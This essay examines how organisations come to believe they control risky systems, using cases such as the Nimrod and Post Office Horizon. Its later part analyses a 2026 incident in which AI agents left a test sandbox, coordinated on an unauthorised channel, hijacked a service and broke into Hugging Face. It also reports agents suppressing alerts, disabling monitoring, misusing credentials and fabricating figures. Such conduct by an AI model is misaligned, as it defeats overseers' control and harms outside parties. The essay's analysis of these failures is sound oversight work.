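Leaders cannot inspect the equipment themselves, so they judge most systems through reviews, plans, statistics and signed statements. Amazon's new rule, for example, requires a colleague's review before an engineer gets broad access to a live system, but the review helps only if the colleague understands what the access could do. An organisation can keep producing all of this evidence after losing the people who made it reliable. Its leaders may then claim control because they believe they have it, have avoided finding out, or are lying.

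### Plans that nobody could carry out

While studying the response to the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the sociologist Lee Clarke told an interviewee that the official clean-up plans "read like fantasy documents". In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he uses the term for plans that promise more than an organisation can deliver and so cannot guide anyone in an emergency. Such plans still reassure the public and the organisation itself. Clarke's *Mission Improbable* describes them as symbols of control, order and stability.

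One calculation in the Alaskan plans assumed that, of 4,000 barrels of spilled oil, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. The other 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500. The total recovered would be 2,500 barrels, or 62.5 per cent. Clarke would call a recovery of 20 per cent a success. During the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, he wrote that nobody had ever recovered that much on open water.

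According to Clarke, the planners took their assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where clean-up can work, and applied them almost unchanged to large spills. The industry claimed it could deal with 8.4 million gallons (200,000 barrels), 50 times the amount in the calculation. Government officials approved the plans without requiring realistic tests of the equipment.

An official can check in an afternoon that a plan exists and covers the required subjects, but testing whether crews could carry it out takes boats, bad weather and money. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a more general explanation of why such gaps between plans and practice last. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments and planning procedures, partly because outsiders expect them. If these structures get in the way of daily work, the organisation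 keeps the two apart and avoids inspecting the work closely.

Clarke chose plans for extreme disasters, so his cases do not show how often ordinary emergency plans fail. Writing a plan can make people notice a hazard, but leaders cannot treat the plan as evidence that their organisation can carry it out until somebody has tried to follow it.

### Numbers that are easier to collect than evidence of control

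Leaders want figures every month, so managers report things that happen often enough to count, as BP did with its injury rates.

On 20 April 2010, a ceremony on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon celebrated seven years without an injury that led to lost working time. The rig exploded the same day, killing 11 people. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) mentions the ceremony as part of a long record that led people on board to expect good results. The crew had been testing whether the cement in the well would hold back oil and gas. They should have treated rising pressure in the drill pipe as a failed test, but they thought of a harmless explanation and accepted a reading from a different pipe.

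Managers can also count safety activities instead of hazards. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, which drew many untrained workers into the trade. Four people died in the following months, two by electrocution after installers used metal staples with reflective foil. For most of 2009, inspectors visited fewer than 1 per cent of the installations. Auditors were looking for fraud, so they concentrated on paperwork, where they would not have found a staple through a live cable.

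Counts of completed work may not change when staff leave. Suppose ten safety engineers complete 40 inspections a month, and then six of them leave. The other four can still complete 40 if they spend 40 per cent as long on each one. The monthly total stays the same, but the engineers no longer have time for things like talking to operators or following up a strange noise.

### Assurance that rests on one test

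In January 2013 batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners, and one of the batteries caught fire. Rae and Alexander trace the assurances about them back to a single documented test in 2006. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded that the fault would not spread to other cells or start a fire. Thales, which designed the system that contained the battery, used GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis. Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's.

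Boeing estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in 10 billion flight hours. Both failures happened within the first 52,000 flight hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one failure in that time would have been about 1 in 190,000.

Rae and Alexander call this arrangement an "inverted pyramid" because a growing number of approvals rested on very little evidence. Each new approval made the battery look safer without adding a new test. Suppose four reviewers check independently, and each would miss a fault one time in ten. All four would miss it one time in 10,000. If three of them accept the first reviewer's result without checking it, the file still has four signatures, but the fault gets through one time in ten.

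A long chain of approvals also makes it easy for each person to assume that somebody else has the knowledge. TSB's board relied on a similar chain of letters about its supplier. In the Australian insulation programme, the risk consultants said they had only helped the department to identify risks and were not experts in them. The department's staff said they were not experts either and had hired the consultants for their expertise.

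### When no news is weak evidence

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than is justified by what it tells them about real problems. GS Yuasa, for example, scanned every 787 battery for stray debris and wrinkles, and rejected less than 1 per cent. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to reveal these defects. NASA analysts made a related mistake before the shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's last. They treated flights with no record of foam loss as flights that had lost no foam, and estimated a 1 per cent chance that the next flight would lose foam from the same area. A later review put the chance at about 10 per cent.

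Bayes' rule, which gives the right change in confidence after new evidence, can measure how much a quiet period is worth. Let C be the leader's initial confidence that the system is under control, and let d be the share of failures that monitoring would catch. Ignoring false alarms, a system under control always produces silence, and a system out of control produces silence with probability 1 − d. After a quiet period, confidence should therefore be

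C ÷ [C + (1 − C) × (1 − d)]

Suppose a leader is 80 per cent confident that a system is working, and monitoring then reports no failure. If monitoring would catch 90 per cent of failures, that confidence should rise to about 98 per cent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1)). If it would catch only 20 per cent, confidence should rise to about 83 per cent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8)).

| Share of failures that monitoring would catch | Confidence after a quiet period |
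|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 0% | 80% |

The leader sees the same empty incident log in every row. If she thinks monitoring catches 90 per cent of failures, she puts the chance that the system is out of control at about 2.4 per cent. But if staff departures have cut the detection rate to 20 per cent, her estimate should be about 17 per cent.

Waiting longer may not help, because monitoring usually misses a failure for a lasting reason, such as nobody left on the team recognising a particular alarm. It will then miss the same failure every month, and confidence should stay near 83 per cent. If the weak monitoring instead had a fresh 20 per cent chance of catching the failure each month, a year with no failures detected would justify about 98 per cent confidence. OpenAI's admission that its Astra model had become harder to monitor also makes a quiet log from Astra less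 reassuring.

The fault log can look better after safety staff leave, because with fewer people searching for faults, reports may fall even as faults increase. To check whether a drop in reports reflects fewer faults or weaker detection, a leader can have someone plant harmless faults and count how many the monitoring team catches.

### Overseers who cannot oversee

Many organisations answer worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will check them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do the checking these policies expect. He argued that the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and software suppliers escape responsibility when an algorithm does harm. It is then easy to blame the person who approved the decision.

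An overseer needs enough time to examine a decision, enough knowledge to recognise a bad one, and the power to change it. Suppose a benefits officer has to review 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Her screen displays the result but not the reasons, and she needs a manager's permission to reverse it. Her department can still truthfully say that a person reviews every decision. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the Ford School reports that Green made a similar point about content moderation and account bans, mentioning the tight schedules and many cases that overseers face.

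An officer who reverses one in a hundred of an algorithm's decisions may be missing most of its errors, but her managers may conclude that the algorithm is right 99 per cent of the time. They could estimate how many errors she catches by adding cases with known errors to her queue.

An officer who catches a few errors is still better than none, as long as the department doesn't adopt a worse algorithm because she is there. That is a real risk. The risk communication consultant Sandman (2018) points out that people take every precaution as a sign that they are safer than before, and may then see other precautions as unnecessary. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting it. This would be slow for minor decisions, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the algorithm.

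### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the wider causes, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had created the danger in three stages, by installing the original duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979, and making the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

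In 1998, eight years before the fire, a team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned the Ministry of Defence about low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, officials dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

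The ministry then cut and reorganised for years. In 2000 it merged the logistics branches of the army, navy and air force, and the head of the new organisation set a target of cutting its costs by 20 per cent within about five years. In 2002 the consultancy McKinsey recommended cutting the organisation's staff by 20 to 40 per cent, and the ministry agreed. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety, whose team had given the 1998 warning, also disappeared.

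The ministry also divided its work among about 100 project teams, each responsible for a type of equipment, and removed layers of management that used to check their work. The leader of the Nimrod team told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the tier of senior officers above him. His team had to cut costs and support two wars while looking after a fleet more than 30 years old.

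Regulations introduced in 2002 required military aircraft to have a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Nimrod review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, the Nimrod team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

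In the review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. At meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much was left. The Nimrod team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later classed the duct hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ's staff approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

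Haddon-Cave thought that most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the review called the task "archaeological", because BAE searched old documents for proof that the aircraft was safe when it should have looked for gaps. The refuelling equipment had also been a permanent part of the aircraft for only about 17 years when XV230 caught fire, so the earlier part of the 30-year record revealed little about the combination that destroyed it.

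Haddon-Cave found that the cuts and reorganisation were a significant cause of the accident, because they distracted the Nimrod team and weakened supervision of it. He also found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, which is persuasive because BAE had already listed the duct as a hazard and somebody only had to assess it properly. The link to the cuts is less direct, because QinetiQ's staff could have read the reports whatever the ministry's budget, and Haddon-Cave said that the pressures on the Nimrod team did not excuse its leaders' failures.

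### Horizon and the supplier who knew more

The British Post Office introduced the Horizon computer system in 1999 to keep its branches' accounts. Subpostmasters ran most branches as their own businesses and often had to cover any missing money. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and sometimes prosecuted them. About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

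Fujitsu, the supplier, ran Horizon and kept the log of its known errors, so the Post Office depended on Fujitsu to find out whether a shortfall was real. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, later told a parliamentary committee that she had repeatedly asked whether anyone could alter branch accounts remotely. She said the head of Fujitsu had told her that the system was "like Fort Knox".

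The High Court disagreed in *Bates v Post Office* in December 2019. Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. He compared the Post Office's faith in Horizon to a belief that the earth is flat. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system.

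The prosecutions helped to protect the claim that Horizon was reliable. Each conviction could seem to confirm that money was missing, although the evidence for this came from Horizon. Many subpostmasters also recalled Post Office staff telling them that nobody else had the same trouble. If subpostmasters believed this, they had less reason to look for others, and managers who believed it would treat each new complaint as an isolated case.

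In July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) published the first volume of its final report, on compensation and the harm to victims. Its chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, wrote that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that he was also satisfied that senior and more junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office (2025) apologised on the day the volume was published, and said that it had not listened to postmasters and that "lots of people made choices over two decades".

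The other five volumes will cover those choices. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he still needed some months to finish the volumes. He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he intended to criticise in the second and third volumes, and they may reply before he decides what to publish.

### How to tell error from deception

"Knew or should have known" covers people in different positions. A person makes a sincere error if she believes her false claim. She is wilfully blind if she suspects the claim may be false and avoids finding out. She deceives others if she knows the claim is false or misleading and wants them to believe it.

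Rae and Alexander warn that investigators cannot tell from a person's actions alone whether the person behaved reasonably on a false belief or unreasonably on a true one. Testimony after an accident is also unreliable, because witnesses adjust their memories to fit what they have since learned. Documents from the time are better evidence, especially records of what a person read before making a claim.

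| | Sincere error | Wilful blindness | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a warning | Investigates, or gives a technical reason for rejecting it | Prevents or narrows an investigation | Hides the warning or denies it |
| Private and public statements | Agree | Few private statements, because the person avoids asking | Conflict |
| Most useful record | Notes of the person's reasoning at the time | The reason given for not investigating | Proof that the person had read the contrary evidence |

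The certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed belongs in the first column, because the regulator found that he had misunderstood it. Most of the people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" probably belong there too. QinetiQ's approval is harder to place. Its staff may have believed that the aircraft was safe, but their approval implied that they had read the reports, and they knew whether they had. BAE came closest to deception, because Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately concealed unfinished work from its customer. Even so, someone at BAE could have hidden the work and still believed that the aircraft was safe.

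In 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote a report defending the Horizon system, which later became evidence in the Horizon inquiry. He argued against an independent review partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and any sign of doubt about Horizon could halt every prosecution. This is a reason to avoid finding out whether Horizon worked, and has no bearing on whether it did. A record like this points to wilful blindness, although Ismay told the inquiry that he had been asked only for reasons to be confident in the system.

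Later documents make it harder to believe that the Post Office was sincerely mistaken. In 2013 an outside barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose errors he knew about. In 2014 the accountancy firm Deloitte reported that Fujitsu could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's approval. In 2015 the Post Office was still telling the public that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit the transactions a branch had recorded. Adding a transaction is arguably different from editing one, but a subpostmaster who read the denial would have concluded that nobody else could change her accounts.

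An organisation can also publish a false statement without anyone lying, if the press officer who writes it has never seen the report that contradicts it. To prove deception, an investigator must show that a particular person knew the truth and made or approved the claim anyway. No court has yet decided whether any of the Post Office's leaders did this. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that police are waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before recommending charges.

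### When leaders can reasonably rely on others

Leaders accused of false claims often reply that they had to trust their experts. A bank's chief executive cannot test its software, and a minister cannot inspect thousands of roofs. At the inquiry into the Australian insulation programme, a lawyer asked the minister whether he should have found out how high the remaining risk was. The minister answered that his briefing had described how officials would manage the risk, and that it was his department's job to tell him if he needed to know more.

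An organisation would stop working if its leaders checked everything themselves, and their checks would often be worse than their staff's. Leaders can reasonably rely on an assurance when it comes from people who have examined the system, who would not suffer for reporting bad news, and whose methods have caught faults before. If a monitoring team has recently found nine out of ten planted faults, leaders have much more reason to trust it when it reports no problems than to trust a team nobody has tested.

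Leaders also have to ask questions that require no technical knowledge. A senior officer with no training in aircraft design could have asked how many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open. An honest answer would have stopped the approval of BAE's work. TSB's directors could have asked to see the supplier's letter. After several staff leave, a chief executive can ask which of last year's assurances came from them and who has repeated their checks.

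After a credible warning, a leader who repeats an old assurance is relying on people who may have made the mistake, unless someone independent of them has investigated. The Post Office's trust in Fujitsu may have been reasonable when Horizon was new. But Fujitsu had a commercial interest in saying that its own system worked, so trusting it became much less reasonable as subpostmasters all over the country reported shortfalls they could not explain.

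## What did OpenAI know about its agents in summer 2026?

OpenAI built and ran its own system, so when something went wrong its staff could see far more than the Post Office, which depended on a supplier to find out what was wrong with Horizon. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later published a timeline of the attack and the weeks before it, which readers can compare with its other public statements.

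### The attack and its discovery

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep agents off the internet. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that it had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. A model that OpenAI used only for research was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, played a smaller part.

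Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools detected unusual activity in OpenAI's network. Staff investigating it the next day found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

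On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says instead that the company's own tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and that it needed Hugging Face's information to confirm where else the agents had been. In both versions, OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible a week after the attack ended.

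The best figures on the scale of the attack come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, the non-profit evaluator, and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately but that communicated on a message board it had not authorised. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 24 eight-hour days to read all the messages and files. OpenAI therefore could not have supervised the agents by having someone read the messages as they were sent, and depended on automatic monitoring.

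### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The table lists them in chronological order, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
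| 27 June | Set off a security alert | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and began repairs |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response recorded |
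| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | No response recorded |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | A security alert led staff to the attack |

By the end of June, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the company reported that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault in one service. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and two days later the tests were running again.

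This resembles the certification of MCAS, where separate groups each had part of the information. OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone lacked the authority to stop the test on 27 June. The on-call staff considered stopping it and decided not to. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alerts, which would have given them a harmless explanation for the alerts. But they had also discovered that the agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, which a hacking test does not explain.

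Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI paused its cyber tests in early July, and the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to work out why supposedly isolated agents kept looking for one another, and whether they would do it again.

OpenAI published two documents about the incident on 26 August and judged these warnings slightly differently in each. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". The report's wording leaves open whether the staff had acted reasonably on what they knew, while the blog post's is closer to an admission that the company had failed.

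### What OpenAI had told the public

California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. OpenAI (2026) still called its test environment "highly isolated" when it announced the incident on 21 July.

| Assurance | What OpenAI reported in August |
|---|---|
| Test environments were secure enough to stop models breaking out (as California describes it) | Agents had reached the internet without permission in May and July |
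| Experiments took place under constant oversight (as California describes it) | The monitors that check models' reasoning did not run on these tests |
| The test environment was "highly isolated" (OpenAI, 21 July) | A team had seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May |
| OpenAI's security team discovered the activity itself (OpenAI, 21 July) | The alert came six days after the attack ended |

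The first two rows rely on the state's summary of OpenAI's promises. A court would need the original statements, because a promise to work towards secure testing is different from a claim to have achieved it.

Before the attack, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. But it did not monitor the reasoning of agents in the ExploitGym runs, where it had deliberately reduced other safeguards. A spokesperson could therefore have misled people about those runs by saying, truthfully, that the company monitored its models extensively.

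OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company reviewed the incident in hindsight, using monitoring methods it had already improved to catch this kind of behaviour. A better test would be whether the monitor catches a kind of misbehaviour that its designers have not seen before.

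OpenAI has not confirmed some other claims. In a letter of 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) quoted press reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. They also quoted four people familiar with OpenAI's training who said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at high speed. If so, OpenAI's staff had much the same problem as the operators Bainbridge described, who could not check a computer's decisions as quickly as it made them. But the letter repeats what unnamed people told journalists, and OpenAI has admitted that its monitors did not run on these tests, not that anybody had disconnected them.

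### OpenAI's first explanation was wrong

In its July announcement, OpenAI said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Most early press coverage gave the same explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents' recorded reasoning was mostly about how the automatic scorer worked, because they assumed it would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

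OpenAI had labelled its July findings preliminary, and a company is bound to get some things wrong in the first two days of an investigation. The error still matters because the right remedy depends on the explanation, and hiding the answers more securely would have done little about agents that already had them.

The investigation also revealed facts about the test and the training that OpenAI's staff had apparently not connected beforehand. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. According to Axios, agents in one training run had also received rewards after using unintended methods to get round missing or broken tools. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally made such behaviour more likely, then given the agents tasks that might have no proper solution and a great deal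 of computing time to keep trying.

### What the outside investigators could not check

METR and Redwood Research provide strong independent support for the account of the attack, but they did not investigate what OpenAI's managers knew. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the warnings in May, which came before that period, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

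The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The researchers accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers wrote that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

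They also acknowledged that they had considered whether a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices. They stood by their conclusions. This openness is a reason to trust what they wrote about the agents, but OpenAI itself is still the main source for the late May sighting, the decision on 27 June and what leaders understood on 5 July.

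Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the wording encouraged the agents to persist.

### Incidents that came out later

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026). In one, a model looked for financial figures using somebody else's access key without permission, failed to get them, and made them up. In another, models in separate training runs used an internal store of software to exchange messages. OpenAI also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

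OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Under the company's new rules, any employee can report an incident and ask for it to be made public, but technical staff decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six incidents as a measure of how often its models misbehave.

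Some of the incidents went unnoticed for days or weeks. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that an incident on 18 July was discovered 22 days later, on 9 August, and that one on 15 May was discovered after ten days. OpenAI learned of the May incident at about the time its staff were seeing the first unauthorised messages between agents.

According to the same article, OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent while training its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may well behave better. But OpenAI has said that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so it would help to know whether the company had tested its ability to find such instructions in both models' summaries.

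According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The complaint also refers to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. The alleged access in Australia came before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about it at the time, it had another warning before that attack. If it found out only afterwards, the case is further evidence of slow detection.

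In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California cites both disclosures. They support the claim that control is difficult, but they came too late to show what OpenAI knew in June.

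### California's case and OpenAI's answer

California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which under state law is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

California says in the complaint that OpenAI has admitted to the state more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* puts the public total at 27, which would leave at least 53 cases undisclosed. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues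 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's wording could suggest 80 similar attacks. Without a definition of lost control, the number could include anything from a brief breach of a test's rules to a break-in.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Established by OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators |
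| About 700 agents took part | Found by the outside investigators |
| Staff saw warning signs from late May | Admitted by OpenAI |
| Monitors of the agents' reasoning did not run on the tests | Admitted by OpenAI |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Admitted by OpenAI, according to California |
| The leaders handling the July outage did not understand the message board | Stated by OpenAI, outside the scope of the independent investigation |
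| OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards | Alleged by California |
| OpenAI's statements about safety misled the public | Alleged by California |
| A culture of growth before safety led to the attack | Alleged by California |

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the problem. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

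The second point has some support. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own systems, and METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. If every laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, the attack alone is weak evidence that OpenAI is worse than its rivals. But the complaint is also about what OpenAI told the public, and other companies' difficulties do not make those statements accurate.

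OpenAI was unusually open about the Hugging Face attack. It published a 37-page report and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. California alleges that the company was much less open about everything else, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI may have explained this incident in detail and said little about 80 others.

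Under California's law on unfair business practices, the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Whether anyone at OpenAI lied is a separate question, which depends on what the people behind a particular statement knew when they made it. The published record fits a less deliberate failure at least as well, in which a team and some on-call staff saw the danger but the people in charge did not hear about it or did not understand it. Useful documents would include any message the team sent in late May, the on-call staff's notes from 27 June, and any record of the reasons for restarting the tests on 7 July. The outside investigators had no power to demand records like these, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce them.

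The case had no ruling yet when IBTimes UK described it in November. The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that, in his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta repeated the accusation that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 4 December 2026) covers separate cases that eight other states brought in October. These concern ChatGPT's risks to children and other vulnerable users, so they are unlikely to establish what the company knew about its agents.

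California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's conduct after 20 July is evidence that some of its internal checks still worked. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the models it was preparing to release. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published its report on 26 August. It also delayed Astra. These decisions slowed OpenAI in a competitive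 market, so they were more than a public gesture.

They also came after the damage. A company can be good at stopping after a disaster but still fail to recognise one in time. Two events in September are better evidence of whether the checks had improved. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. Its August safeguards had not prevented the breach, but this time it responded to a warning by stopping, which it had not done on 27 June.

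Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Reuters summarised, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the strongest evidence in the company's favour, because managers gave up a planned launch after tests found a problem. However, holding back a release protects only people who would have used or encountered the released model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, and one of the models they ran on was never intended for release.

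### Did the safety reorganisation play a part?

OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff in the same summer. It reportedly divided up the Preparedness team's work at the end of July, more than two weeks after the attack. It dismissed three safety researchers in October. Both events came too late to explain why staff let the test continue in June.

OpenAI merged its safety teams into research in July, but agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages since May. Preparations for the merger could have distracted managers or left it unclear who should hear about the warnings, much as reorganisation distracted the Nimrod team. Nothing in OpenAI's account supports or excludes this. The company had dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February, before the messages began, so its loss could have mattered, but there is no evidence that it would have received the warnings.

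The attack could also have led OpenAI to change who was responsible for safety, or the pace of OpenAI's work could have led to both hurried tests and repeated reorganisations. The order of events does not show which of these happened. An investigator would need to know who received the warnings in May and June, whom those people reported to, and whether anyone who would have understood the message board had recently left or changed jobs.

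## Does losing safety staff make accidents more likely?

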